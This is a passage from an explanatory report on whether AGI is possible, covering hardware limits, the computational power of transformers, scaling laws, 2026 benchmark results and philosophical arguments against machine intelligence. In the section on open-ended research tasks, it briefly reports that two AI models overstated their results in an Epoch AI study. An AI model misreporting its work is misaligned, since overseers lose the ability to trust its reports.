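His point about one-off features holds up better. Rubin's 4-bit training speed is 3.5 times that of the previous generation, but its 16-bit speed is a little less than double. Much of the improvement therefore comes from low precision, and there is little room to reduce precision below four bits. Still, Rubin is the kind of significant improvement he said would not come, and its memory is more than twice as fast as a B200's.

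Dettmers argues that scaling has "maybe one, maybe two more years" left because steady progress in AI requires exponentially more computing. While chips were improving exponentially, developers could get steady progress for steadily rising costs. Without that improvement, costs rise exponentially and soon become unaffordable.

Fu replied that the models of 2025 came from older hardware, and that the effects of clusters of 100,000 or more of the latest chips were not yet visible. Those effects have since begun to appear. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that Huang said OpenAI's Astra had trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips and had achieved AGI. Huang's company sells those chips, so his opinion on AGI is weak evidence, but the cluster is the size Fu expected.

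Progress showed no sign of ending by November 2026, eleven months after the essay. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing used to train leading models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, appeared. Other models improved by 6 points a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year because of better algorithms, better hardware and competition.

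Dettmers is right about the cost. If training computation grows fivefold a year and the amount a dollar buys grows only 1.49-fold, spending has to more than triple each year. Hennessy makes a similar comparison between the demand for computing and the improvement in graphics chips, and thinks that just scaling up existing models is unlikely to achieve AGI. Budgets can't grow that fast for long, which limits how much developers can spend searching for a generally intelligent program, but this limit has no bearing on whether a chip could run one.

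The two men also mean different things by AGI. Dettmers requires it to do physical work as well, and argues that data for training robots is too expensive to collect. That argument doesn't apply to a definition based on cognitive tasks. Dettmers still recommends using today's systems. His advice, according to the description of The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026), where the two appeared together, is to "use agents or be left behind".

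### An earlier forecast

Dettmers had made a similar prediction around 2020 in a comment on the forum LessWrong, where he wrote that AGI would be "physically impossible with classical computers". His reasons included the size of atoms, how much heat a surface can shed, the speed of light and the slowness of large memories. He expected chips to reach all these limits within a couple of years. He thought a further hundredfold gain in capability was realistic, and that networks that use only some of their parts for each token might multiply that by another 10 to 100.

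He didn't say how to measure capability. If it is measured by training computation, growth has already reached the top of his range, since Epoch AI estimates a rise of about 10,000-fold since 2020. Individual chips have improved much less. Rubin is about 13 times as fast as the A100 of 2020 at 16-bit arithmetic, so most of the growth came from using more chips for longer. His biggest error was to expect that communication delays would tightly limit how many chips could usefully work together.

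Dettmers's standard for AGI in 2020 was also stricter than matching a typical person on most tasks, because he required a system that never makes "silly" mistakes. He added that if such mistakes were allowed and a system only had to solve problems better than people on average, he would largely agree with the forecast of another researcher in the discussion. His claim that AGI is impossible therefore didn't cover this lower standard.

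### Chips that work differently

The 207-fold limit applies only to digital chips that keep memory and arithmetic separate and lose the energy of each switch as heat. Ho and colleagues exclude optical, analogue and reversible designs, and designs that compute inside memory. All of these exist at least as prototypes, with mixed results.

Optical chips do arithmetic with light, which can pass through a circuit with little loss. In 2025 the company Lightmatter reported an optical processor that ran several standard neural networks almost as accurately as digital hardware. It did 65.5 × 10¹² operations a second on about 80 watts, or 0.8 × 10¹² per joule, which is less efficient than an H100. The processor uses some of its energy to convert numbers from electrical signals to light and back.

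Analogue chips can avoid fetching weights. They store each weight as the conductance of a memory cell and apply the inputs as electrical signals. The current through each cell is then the product of its weight and input, and the currents add up in a shared wire. IBM researchers reported in 2023 that such a chip reached 12.4 × 10¹² operations per joule, about four times the H100's peak for 8-bit numbers. But they needed five chips to hold a speech recognition network with 45 million weights, and the network was slightly less accurate than the digital version. The largest language models have more than 10,000 times as many weights, and analogue errors can build up from layer to layer.

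Some brain-like chips imitate neurons that send spikes. Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses, and uses at most 2,600 watts. About 780 of these machines would have as many synapses as a brain and use up to about two megawatts. Hardware on that scale could therefore be built, but nobody knows how to connect or train such a network to do what a brain does.

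IBM's NorthPole chip does ordinary digital arithmetic but keeps memory next to computation. In 2024 IBM reported that 16 of them ran a language model with three billion weights in under a millisecond per token, and were about 73 times as energy-efficient as the fastest graphics chip in the comparison. This result is much better than those from optical and analogue chips, but each NorthPole chip stores only 224 megabytes, so a model with a trillion 4-bit weights would need more than 2,000 of them. Groq's chips also keep weights in on-chip memory, and Nvidia now sells racks of them to work alongside Rubin. Nvidia projects up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt for models with a trillion weights, but has not yet measured this.

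Reversible chips could in theory save the most energy, because they reuse the energy of each switch. The start-up Vaire Computing reported in 2025 that small circuits on a test chip had recovered some of their energy, but these circuits are still far from a processor that can run a neural network.

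## What trained neural networks can compute (from 2017)

Better chips will produce AGI only if the programs running on them can do the right computations. Nearly all leading AI systems are transformers, a kind of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Theorists have since found strict limits on what a transformer can compute when it has to answer immediately. Those limits largely disappear if it can write out intermediate steps first, so the harder question is whether training finds networks that use this ability well.

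### How a transformer predicts the next token

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and its position. The vectors then go through a fixed number of layers, each with two parts (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*). The first part, attention, brings in information from earlier positions. It scores each position's relevance, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and mixes the information in those proportions. A score of s gets a weight proportional to eˢ, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The second part is a small network that transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model uses the final vector to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, which completes one pass. Software then picks a token, adds it to the text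 and starts the next pass.

### The universal approximation theorem

The best-known result about what neural networks can represent is older than the transformer. George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik and his colleagues, proved versions of it in 1989. Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, gives a simple form. For any continuous function g on a closed and bounded set of inputs S, and any error ε greater than zero, there is a neural network f such that

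max |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε, over all x in S

In a network with one input, two artificial neurons that switch on sharply at slightly different points produce a narrow bump when one's output is subtracted from the other's. Enough of these bumps, side by side and at the right heights, can approximate any continuous curve.

The theorem has three restrictions.

- The function must be continuous. A network of this kind cannot closely match a sudden jump at every point around it.
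- The inputs must be bounded. A network that matches x² between 0 and 10 may be wildly wrong at 20.
- The theorem only establishes that a suitable network exists. It doesn't provide the weights, a way to find them or a practical limit on the network's size. With ten bumps for each input, a function of 100 inputs would need 10¹⁰⁰ of them, which is little better than a lookup table.

The first two restrictions hardly matter for language. A model that reads a limited number of tokens from a fixed vocabulary has only finitely many possible inputs, and some continuous function passes through any finite set of separate points. The third restriction is much more serious. Bui compares the theorem to the observation that some English sentence probably describes quantum gravity perfectly.

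### The limits of a single pass

The theorem also allows a different network for each task size, whereas a trained transformer has the same number of layers however long its input is. In 2022 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal worked out how this limits what a transformer can compute.

Researchers compared transformers with circuits made of simple gates. A threshold gate, for example, outputs 1 if at least a certain number of its inputs are 1. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which is how many steps must happen one after another. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve with a depth that stays fixed as the input length n grows and a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

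Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer answering in a single pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. Roughly, this is because a circuit of fixed depth can do all the arithmetic in one layer, and a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so the whole computation also has a fixed depth. They assumed that the number of bits in each of the model's numbers grows only as log n, where n is the length of the text, which is enough to specify a position in it. Earlier proofs that transformers can simulate any Turing machine assumed infinite precision, according to *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024). Chiang's *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) found that the limit holds even at far higher precision than anyone would use.

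Real chips store each number in a fixed number of bits, which can tighten the limit. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer with this restriction cannot tell in a single pass whether a long enough string contains an odd or even number of 1s.

Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that transformers have this limit because they process all positions at once, which makes them quick to train. Any equally parallel design may be equally shallow. But they note that their result concerns exact answers on sufficiently long inputs, so a transformer might still solve short cases easily. Ruling out many particular problems also depends on an unproven conjecture. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, nobody has even proved that TC⁰ leaves out any tractable problem.

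### Five balls in five cups

A simple puzzle shows the limits of a single pass through a network. Five cups, A to E, hold balls numbered 1 to 5, and someone repeatedly swaps the contents of two cups. The task is to work out which cup holds ball 5 at the end.

| Swap | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| A and C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| C and E | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
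| B and D | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| A and E | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

It ends up in cup C. To answer in one pass, a network has to combine all the swaps within its fixed number of layers. It could combine them in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes about 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. But each doubling of the list adds a round, so a long enough list needs more rounds than the network's layers can carry out.

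With four balls, a fixed-depth shortcut works for lists of any length. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the five-ball puzzle is as hard as any problem in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth proportional to log n. If a fixed-depth threshold circuit could solve the five-ball puzzle for every length, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same. Most researchers think they are different.

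If the network writes out the table, it can compute each row from only the row above and the next swap. It repeats this one small calculation for each row, so a long list needs no more layers than a short one.

Experiments support this. Li and colleagues trained small transformers to combine rearrangements of five items. Without written steps, most models got about 20% right, the same as guessing one of five positions, but those that wrote out the steps solved the task. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports a more direct test on a similar puzzle with 60 possible answers. Models trained to write steps solved the puzzle at every length tested, up to 128 moves, but erasing the steps reduced their accuracy to about the 1 in 60 expected from guessing.

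Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) found in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that this limit also applies to the main state-space models, a rival to transformers that was supposed to be better at keeping track of changes. An older kind of network, which updates an internal state after every token, learned the task with a single layer. But it has to process the tokens in order, which makes it slower to train on parallel hardware.

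### How far written steps can go

AI researchers call these written steps a chain of thought. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out how much more a transformer can compute with different numbers of steps.

| Written steps, for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | at most slightly more |
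| About n | everything a finite automaton can, including the five-ball puzzle |
| A fixed power of n | exactly P, the tractable yes-or-no problems |

The proof shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. Each token records what the machine wrote and how its head moved. To read the symbol under the head, the transformer adds up the past movements to get the head's position, then finds the last time the head was there. The proof uses an idealised form of attention and a slight change to the standard design.

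If a generally intelligent program exists, some transformer could therefore run it in principle, given enough memory. Running it at one step per token would usually be far too slow. At 100 tokens a second, 10¹⁵ steps would take over 300,000 years. A useful system has to do most of its work in parallel within each pass and write out only the steps that must happen in sequence.

Producing more text helps a model only if the text contains results that later steps use. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model printed a row of dots before its answer and did no better than when it answered directly.

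### Adding a memory

A transformer can read only a limited amount of text at once, so without outside memory it is strictly a finite automaton, like any other computer with a fixed amount of memory. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) showed that adding external memory makes an existing language model universal without changing its weights.

Schuurmans used Google's Flan-U-PaLM to imitate a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. A memory outside the model held the machine's tape and one prompt for each state. At each step, a simple program inserted the current symbol into the current prompt, and the model's reply specified what to write, which way to move and which prompt to use next. Schuurmans tested all 29 prompts that could occur, with the model's randomness turned off. Every reply was correct, so the system would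 imitate the machine correctly for any number of steps.

A later version needed no separate memory. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro read from the front of a long text and add its output to the end, so the text served as the tape. The model correctly applied each of the 2,027 rules it had to follow. Language models normally generate text differently, placing new tokens straight after the ones they have just read.

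Universality is easy to achieve, since a table with 30 entries can be enough. Schuurmans also found the first model brittle and could not get it to handle "if-then-else" instructions reliably. But his result means that language models with enough memory have the same ultimate limits as other computers. Anyone who thinks these models cannot reach AGI has to argue from their speed, reliability or training.

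### What training finds

All these results concern what a network could do with the right weights, which training may never reach.

For example, Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, asked an open model with 27 billion weights for the result of two successive rearrangements of five items. Without visible reasoning, it got 3 of 100 cases right and usually just copied the second rearrangement. When it wrote out its steps, it got 96 right. There are only 14,400 possible pairs, so a network that size could easily store every answer. The theorem about long inputs doesn't explain this failure, and Lee warns against using it to explain errors on short ones. The model's training had not produced the ability to answer without writing out the steps.

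*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) notes that success at this kind of task depends on a few critical tokens among many unimportant ones, and that standard training can fail to pick them out. Another approach is to reward a model only for correct final answers and let it discover useful steps for itself. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason, but Only With the Right Data* (2026) finds that this can work, depending on the training examples.

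The theory also assumes that every step is correct. A model that gets 99.9% of its steps right will complete 1,000 in a row only 37% of the time. Lee gave ten recent models five lists of 1,000 room swaps among five people, a version of the ball puzzle. Three models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, got all five lists right by reasoning alone, while five others solved at most one. Sonnet typically used about 3,000 tokens of reasoning for 100 swaps and 28,000 for 1,000, close to the proportional growth expected from the theory.

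Lee, who works for a company called Attractor Dynamics, then had models list the swaps and a small conventional program apply them. Eight models got all five of the 1,000-swap lists right, including four that had solved none by themselves. Two small models, each with 4 billion weights, got three right. The method was also more than ten times as fast for Sonnet. A language model that can run ordinary software can use it for calculations that need to be reliable.

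### Scaling laws

Scaling laws are formulas that predict how much a model improves as developers make it bigger and train it on more data. They concern the loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, though later researchers got somewhat different values from the same data. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on infinite data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow.

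For a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Increasing both numbers tenfold takes about 100 times as much computing and lowers the loss to 1.81. The probability the model assigns to the correct token, averaged as a geometric mean, rises from about 14% to 16%.

The formula doesn't predict what the larger model will be able to do. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a skill that matters for one token in a million hardly affects it. Small improvements can also suddenly raise the success rate on a task. If an answer takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it succeeds in 0.5% of attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds in 61%.

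Researchers can measure how scores on a particular test have risen with computing power and extend the trend to predict future scores. Genewein and colleagues report that such predictions have worked well over a limited range but sometimes fail. Bui objects that scaling laws are only observations, and that almost any steadily falling curve looks straight on a logarithmic graph over a short enough range. This objection is a good reason not to extend the trends very far, but it is not evidence that progress will stop.

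### Tests on new tasks in 2026

The best evidence of how general today's networks are comes from tasks they have not seen before, since neither the theorems nor the scaling laws settle the question. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79%, according to two posts by Zvi Mowshowitz. Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

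Some of this rise may come from training on similar games, which developers could do once the format was public. Even so, the rise is strong evidence that transformers can do more than repeat their training data.

Models have also solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% when the set launched in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Together with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, this result leaves little doubt that trained networks can do very difficult mathematics.

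Easy questions are a better test of whether models match a typical person. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google collected 544 questions that people find easy, based on ones that at least one model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right on every repeated attempt and every slightly different version of a question. People make mistakes too, so the gap between models and people is probably a bit smaller than 14 points, but it is still a significant weakness. Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text.

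Models also did badly on an open-ended research task. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments that cost thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. This shows that models that succeed on well-defined problems can still fail at research in which nobody knows the answer in advance. It doesn't show that they fall short of AGI, because few people could invent such a method.

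### Whether neural networks are the wrong kind of system

Bui argues that neural networks cannot become AGI at any scale because they are "static" function approximators. A separate algorithm does the learning, and the weights stay fixed once training ends. The network itself neither learns nor reorganises its own structure. On this view, a large language model is a very sophisticated pattern-matcher.

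A system with fixed weights can still learn. A universal Turing machine has a fixed table of rules, but it can run any program, including one that learns, because it can store what the program learns on its tape. A language model can use its text and external memory in the same way. ARC-AGI-3 tests this kind of learning directly, since a model has to discover each game's rules as it plays.

Bui also objects that neural networks handle only smooth, well-behaved functions, and that forcing other kinds of data into that form loses information. This can happen. For example, standard graph neural networks, which repeatedly pass information between connected points, cannot distinguish a ring of six identical points from two separate rings of three, because every point has two neighbours in both cases. But this is a limit of one design, like the limit on a transformer's single pass, and engineers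 can get around it by changing the design or adding information to the input.

Part of the argument concerns "genuine understanding", which Bui thinks requires more than correct behaviour. This report defines AGI only by what a system can do, so a machine could meet the definition even if Bui is right about understanding.

The criticism applies best to current practice. A person can learn a new job over months, whereas a model with fixed weights can only keep what it learns in its text or in an external memory. Developers can already update a model's weights after its release, but this often makes the model worse at things it could do before. As a remedy, Bui proposes a richer architecture built from similar artificial neurons, which would also run on conventional hardware.

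## The claim that minds cannot be modelled (from 2022)

Bui's criticism applies to neural networks. Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, argue that no program of any kind will ever have general intelligence. They made the case in a 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, and defended it in an October 2026 paper. They accept that minds are physical, and unlike Penrose they don't rely on undiscovered physics. They claim that computers can only run mathematical models, and that nobody can obtain a good enough model of a mind.

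### Dreyfus on brains and rules

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a related argument in the 1970s. Planets move in ways that fit differential equations without solving those equations, and a brain might likewise produce intelligent behaviour without computing it. If so, we can't infer from the existence of brains how hard it is to compute intelligence.

Topper (2023), in *Is the Human Brain a Computer?*, replies that natural processes, like computations, take time and energy. An astronomer can calculate where a planet will be next year without waiting a year. On hard problems, soap films form a surface that is smaller only than similar shapes, though they are supposed to reach the smallest possible surface effortlessly. Certain quantum systems are the only physical systems known to be exponentially harder to simulate on a digital computer.

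Dreyfus himself accepted that a digital computer could in principle reproduce human movements "to any degree of accuracy". *Dreyfus and the Dynamical Approach to Cognitive Science* (Lokhorst, 1998) criticises this concession as unproven. Bremermann's limit does not make the calculation physically impossible, although Dreyfus suspected it would. Even the most detailed emulation on Sandberg and Bostrom's list falls well within the limit for a one-kilogram computer.

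He mainly argued against the idea that programmers could write down the rules behind intelligent behaviour. One of his examples was the sentence "The idea is in the pen". People discussing promising authors understand it at once, but a program with rules about what fits inside playpens and fountain pens couldn't interpret it. Adding a rule for exceptions doesn't help much, because people can break that rule too and still be understood.

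This was a good objection to the AI of the time. Today's language models handle such sentences easily without hand-written rules, and they still run on digital computers. Dreyfus had therefore found a limit on writing rules by hand, not on computation.

### Complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture, from complex systems, such as the weather, the stock market and the brain. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists the seven features that the book attributes to complex systems:

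- Their parts and boundaries change over time.
- Different kinds of parts interact in different ways.
- Several physical forces act at once.
- They are non-ergodic, which roughly means that averages over many cases don't predict a single case.
- A supply of energy keeps them from settling into equilibrium.
- Their behaviour depends on a changing context.
- Small differences at the start can become large ones later.

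The argument against AGI then has four premises.

1. The brain is a complex system, and so is the world it deals with.
2. No mathematical model can predict a complex system accurately enough.
3. A computer can only run mathematical models.
4. To match human intelligence, a machine would need an accurate model of the brain or of the world.

If all four are true, AGI is impossible. The book also claims that nobody could build a machine to rival even a crow, according to the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022).

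ChatGPT has weakened an earlier version of the argument. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, claimed that there can be no mathematical model of how people behave in a dialogue, and therefore no program that does the same. Their 2022 book added that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation. ChatGPT came out a few months later, and Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, observes that it arguably does respond appropriately, though he doesn't think it understands what it is saying.

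### What "impossible" means

Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the same university as Smith, says the second premise could mean either that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems or that no method of modelling them could exist. AGI is impossible only if no method could exist, but he finds that the book's evidence supports only the weaker claim.

The book cites the halting problem as an example of mathematical impossibility, but it contains no comparable proof about minds. It appeals to the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to rule out new kinds of mathematics. Rapaport also points out that complex systems are described as "algorithmic" in a textbook on the subject that the book cites. He compares the argument to saying that people can't reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

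A complete model also isn't always necessary. Engineers built steam engines without being able to predict the motion of the steam in detail. The book's standard for self-driving cars is the reliability of a mathematical proof, but human drivers don't meet that standard either.

### Three objections to simulating a brain

The October 2026 paper also responds to the argument that a computer could do what a brain does by simulating it. Landgrebe and Smith make three objections:

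- It is only a conjecture that a universal computer can simulate every finite physical system.
- Nobody could obtain the equations for a brain, or measure the starting state of its roughly 10²⁶ particles and of the surroundings that affect them.
- Even an exact simulation would reproduce only one possible history of one brain, so it could not forecast what happens in an open environment.

The first objection is correct, but it identifies no process in the brain that a computer can't simulate. They also say they don't claim that a complex system is uncomputable once its equations and starting state are known. So a generally intelligent program may exist, and the dispute is about whether anyone can find it.

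The second objection is a strong reason to doubt that anyone could copy a particular person's brain particle by particle, but AGI doesn't require this. Simon compares building AGI to simulating a hurricane. It may be impossible to predict exactly when and where a real hurricane will reach land, but a model can still simulate a new hurricane that behaves like hurricanes in general. Likewise, an AGI only has to be another system with human-level intelligence.

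Landgrebe and Smith (2023) also compare the mind to the weather in *Why machines do not understand*. They say a computer can emulate the mind only partially, as a forecast emulates the weather. But a weather simulation that no longer matches the real weather can still produce realistic storms and calm spells.

People are also evidence that the exact starting state doesn't matter. No two brains have the same arrangement of particles, yet nearly all of them have general intelligence. The human genome's six billion bits are far too few to specify the state of 10²⁶ particles. A growing brain also gets information from its surroundings, but nothing sets each particle's position in advance.

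The third objection would apply to people too. A person's life is also a single history, and nobody can forecast an open environment in detail. A simulated brain with cameras and a body could react to events as they happened, as people do.

### Coping with an unpredictable world

The book's second argument is that people cope with complex systems in their environment, and that a machine could do the same only with accurate models of those systems. Simon asks what "coping" means here, since the best tools people have for dealing with hurricanes are imperfect computer models. Either those models are good enough for coping, in which case a machine doesn't need perfect ones, or people don't cope with hurricanes either.

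One could reply that people cope because their brains are complex systems themselves. Simon answers that digital systems can be complex too. In the Game of Life, for example, simple rules for switching squares on a grid on or off create patterns that grow, collide and change. A neural network in training has several of the seven features, since its weights keep changing and its final weights can depend on its initial ones.

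Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the ability to respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation. By their own account, a brain does this without an accurate mathematical model of the world, so a machine might not need one either. It would need a mechanism that produces good responses, and a program that describes this mechanism could be much simpler than a model that predicts the world.

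### Ergodicity

A process is ergodic if the average over a long stretch of one history is the same as the average over all possible histories. Rolling a fair die is an example. The average will be about 3.5 whether one person rolls it 6,000 times or 6,000 people roll it once each.

Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is equally likely to grow to 1.5 times its size or shrink to 0.6 times. The average of the two multipliers is 1.05, so average wealth grows by 5% a round. But one win and one loss multiply a player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, which is √0.9, or about 0.949, per round, so a typical player loses about 5% a round.

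If every player starts with $100, the results are as follows.

| Rounds | Average wealth | Wealth after equal wins and losses | Players who are ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110.25 | $90 | 25% |
| 10 | $163 | $59 | 38% |
| 100 | $13,150 | $0.52 | 14% |

The average keeps rising because a few extremely lucky players win enormous sums. After 1,000 rounds, only about one player in 7,000 is ahead.

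Machine-learning developers measure a model's errors on a sample of data to estimate its future errors. This works if the future data come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of case remains as likely as before. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its environment are non-ergodic, so the distribution always changes and success in training does not guarantee success later.

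### Whether changing data defeats learning

Even without a guarantee, a model can do well on new data if the patterns it has learned still hold.

Non-ergodic processes can be easy to learn, too. The rules of the gamble never change, so a computer could learn both multipliers from a few rounds and then calculate what will happen to the average and to a typical player. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that this example is much simpler than real complex systems.

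Another example shows how a learner can adapt. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it forever. One coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. The average over all possible histories is 50% heads, but each history averages either 90% or 10%, so the process is non-ergodic. If the first three tosses are heads, the odds are 729 to 1 that it is the 90% coin, so a learner can predict the next toss almost as well as someone who knows which coin it is.

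Solomonoff's limit on prediction mistakes applies to any sequence that a program can produce, even if the process isn't ergodic or its distribution changes. If a sequence switches from one rule to another somewhere in its first million bits, one program can still produce all of it. The program has to contain both rules and the time of the switch, and specifying that time takes only about 20 bits.

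AIXI doesn't assume ergodicity either. Acting is riskier than predicting, so AIXI can make a mistake it can never undo, but so can people. Its guarantees don't extend to real neural networks because it is uncomputable, but they do show that changing data is not, by itself, a mathematical barrier to learning.

The remaining question is whether practical methods can learn good enough models. Landgrebe and Smith believe no practical method can, whether people write down the equations or an algorithm finds a model by adjusting billions of numbers. But they accept that language models have mostly learned correct syntax and can write software effectively if people review the output carefully. Nobody derived either ability from equations for a brain, so the lack of such equations doesn't show what learning can't achieve.

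### The case against benchmarks

Landgrebe and Smith reply that high test scores are poor evidence of general ability. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which leading models scored almost 80%. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on it. The company had examined 138 problems that a strong model failed to solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

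Memorised solutions inflate models' scores, while some of the flawed tests lowered them by rejecting correct answers. On SWE-bench Pro, which includes code that isn't public, leading models scored only about 23% when it was released. Landgrebe and Smith note that its tasks are also longer and harder, so memorisation doesn't explain the whole gap.

Other kinds of test also have problems. When researchers hid some of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions, some commercial models could guess what they were, which suggests that the questions were in their training data. A review of 55 studies found no consistently reliable way to detect such leaks. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that when a measure becomes a target, it stops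 being a good measure.

These are good reasons to distrust small differences between scores. Landgrebe and Smith concede that these reasons don't show AGI to be impossible, and that models are also improving, though more modestly, on tests designed to prevent leaks. But they predict that tests with constantly renewed data will show that machines can't handle text sequences absent from their training.

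Recent results count against that prediction. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released six weeks after their paper, could not have been in Claude's training data, because nobody had proved the hypothesis before. Models also improved rapidly on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games. The models still make mistakes on questions that people find easy, so doubts about their reliability remain reasonable, but they can handle some things that their training data didn't contain.

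### New uses for old things

*How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) offers a different argument, which starts from the fact that people improvise. Someone with a leaking ceiling might wrap a cork in a waxed rag, push it into the hole and tape it in place. A screwdriver can open a tin of paint or wedge a door, and an engine block can serve as a paperweight or crack coconuts.

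They argue that nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, and that one use doesn't follow logically from another. An algorithm, they say, can only make deductions from categories it already has, so it can't discover a truly new use. They conclude that no computer equivalent to a Turing machine can fully achieve AGI. The argument is about intelligence rather than consciousness, because the kind of agency they have in mind doesn't require consciousness and even bacteria have it.

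The lack of a complete list is not a serious obstacle. Nobody can list every prime number, but a short program can test whether any given number is prime. People don't have a complete list of uses for a screwdriver either, but to fix a leak they only need to find one method that works.

The claim about categories is also weaker than it looks. Roli and colleagues accept that a program could work out how to crack a coconut if it knew that coconuts break against hard corners and that the engine block has them. A program that represents shape, weight and hardness could apply the same knowledge to objects it has never encountered, without needing a category for each use. It could also learn by trying things out.

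Roli and colleagues also say that an AI system's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, while an organism's actions come partly from its own history. A reply in the LessWrong discussion *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* points out that a language model's weights and the text it has already processed are a kind of history too.

In principle, a lookup table could produce any series of repairs of limited length, however inventive. So the argument can't show that no program could improvise, only that such a program might be hard to find or too big to run.

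Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, adds that organisms can set their own goals because they build and maintain themselves, whereas algorithms can't. That may be an important difference between living things and machines. But AGI means being able to do cognitive tasks, and an employee can do those well while working towards someone else's goals.

### The abstraction fallacy

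In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, published in March 2026, Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind argues that computation is a way of describing physical events, not something that happens in matter by itself. A chip contains only voltages, which count as 0s and 1s because a person, whom Lerchner calls a "mapmaker", has decided which voltages stand for which symbol. A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical change, but it doesn't change the computation if both voltages stand for 1. People could easily mistake this argument for another case against AGI.

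On this view, a mapmaker must have experiences before there can be any symbols, so manipulating symbols can't create experience. The abstraction fallacy is mistaking a description for the thing it describes. Lerchner compares a conscious program to a simulation of photosynthesis, which may be perfectly accurate but makes no glucose.

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, trace the idea back to several earlier writers, including Searle. They defend it against philosophers who say that computation is a real property of physical mechanisms. They reply that the physical facts alone don't settle where a system's boundaries are or which of its states count as the same, so someone still has to choose.

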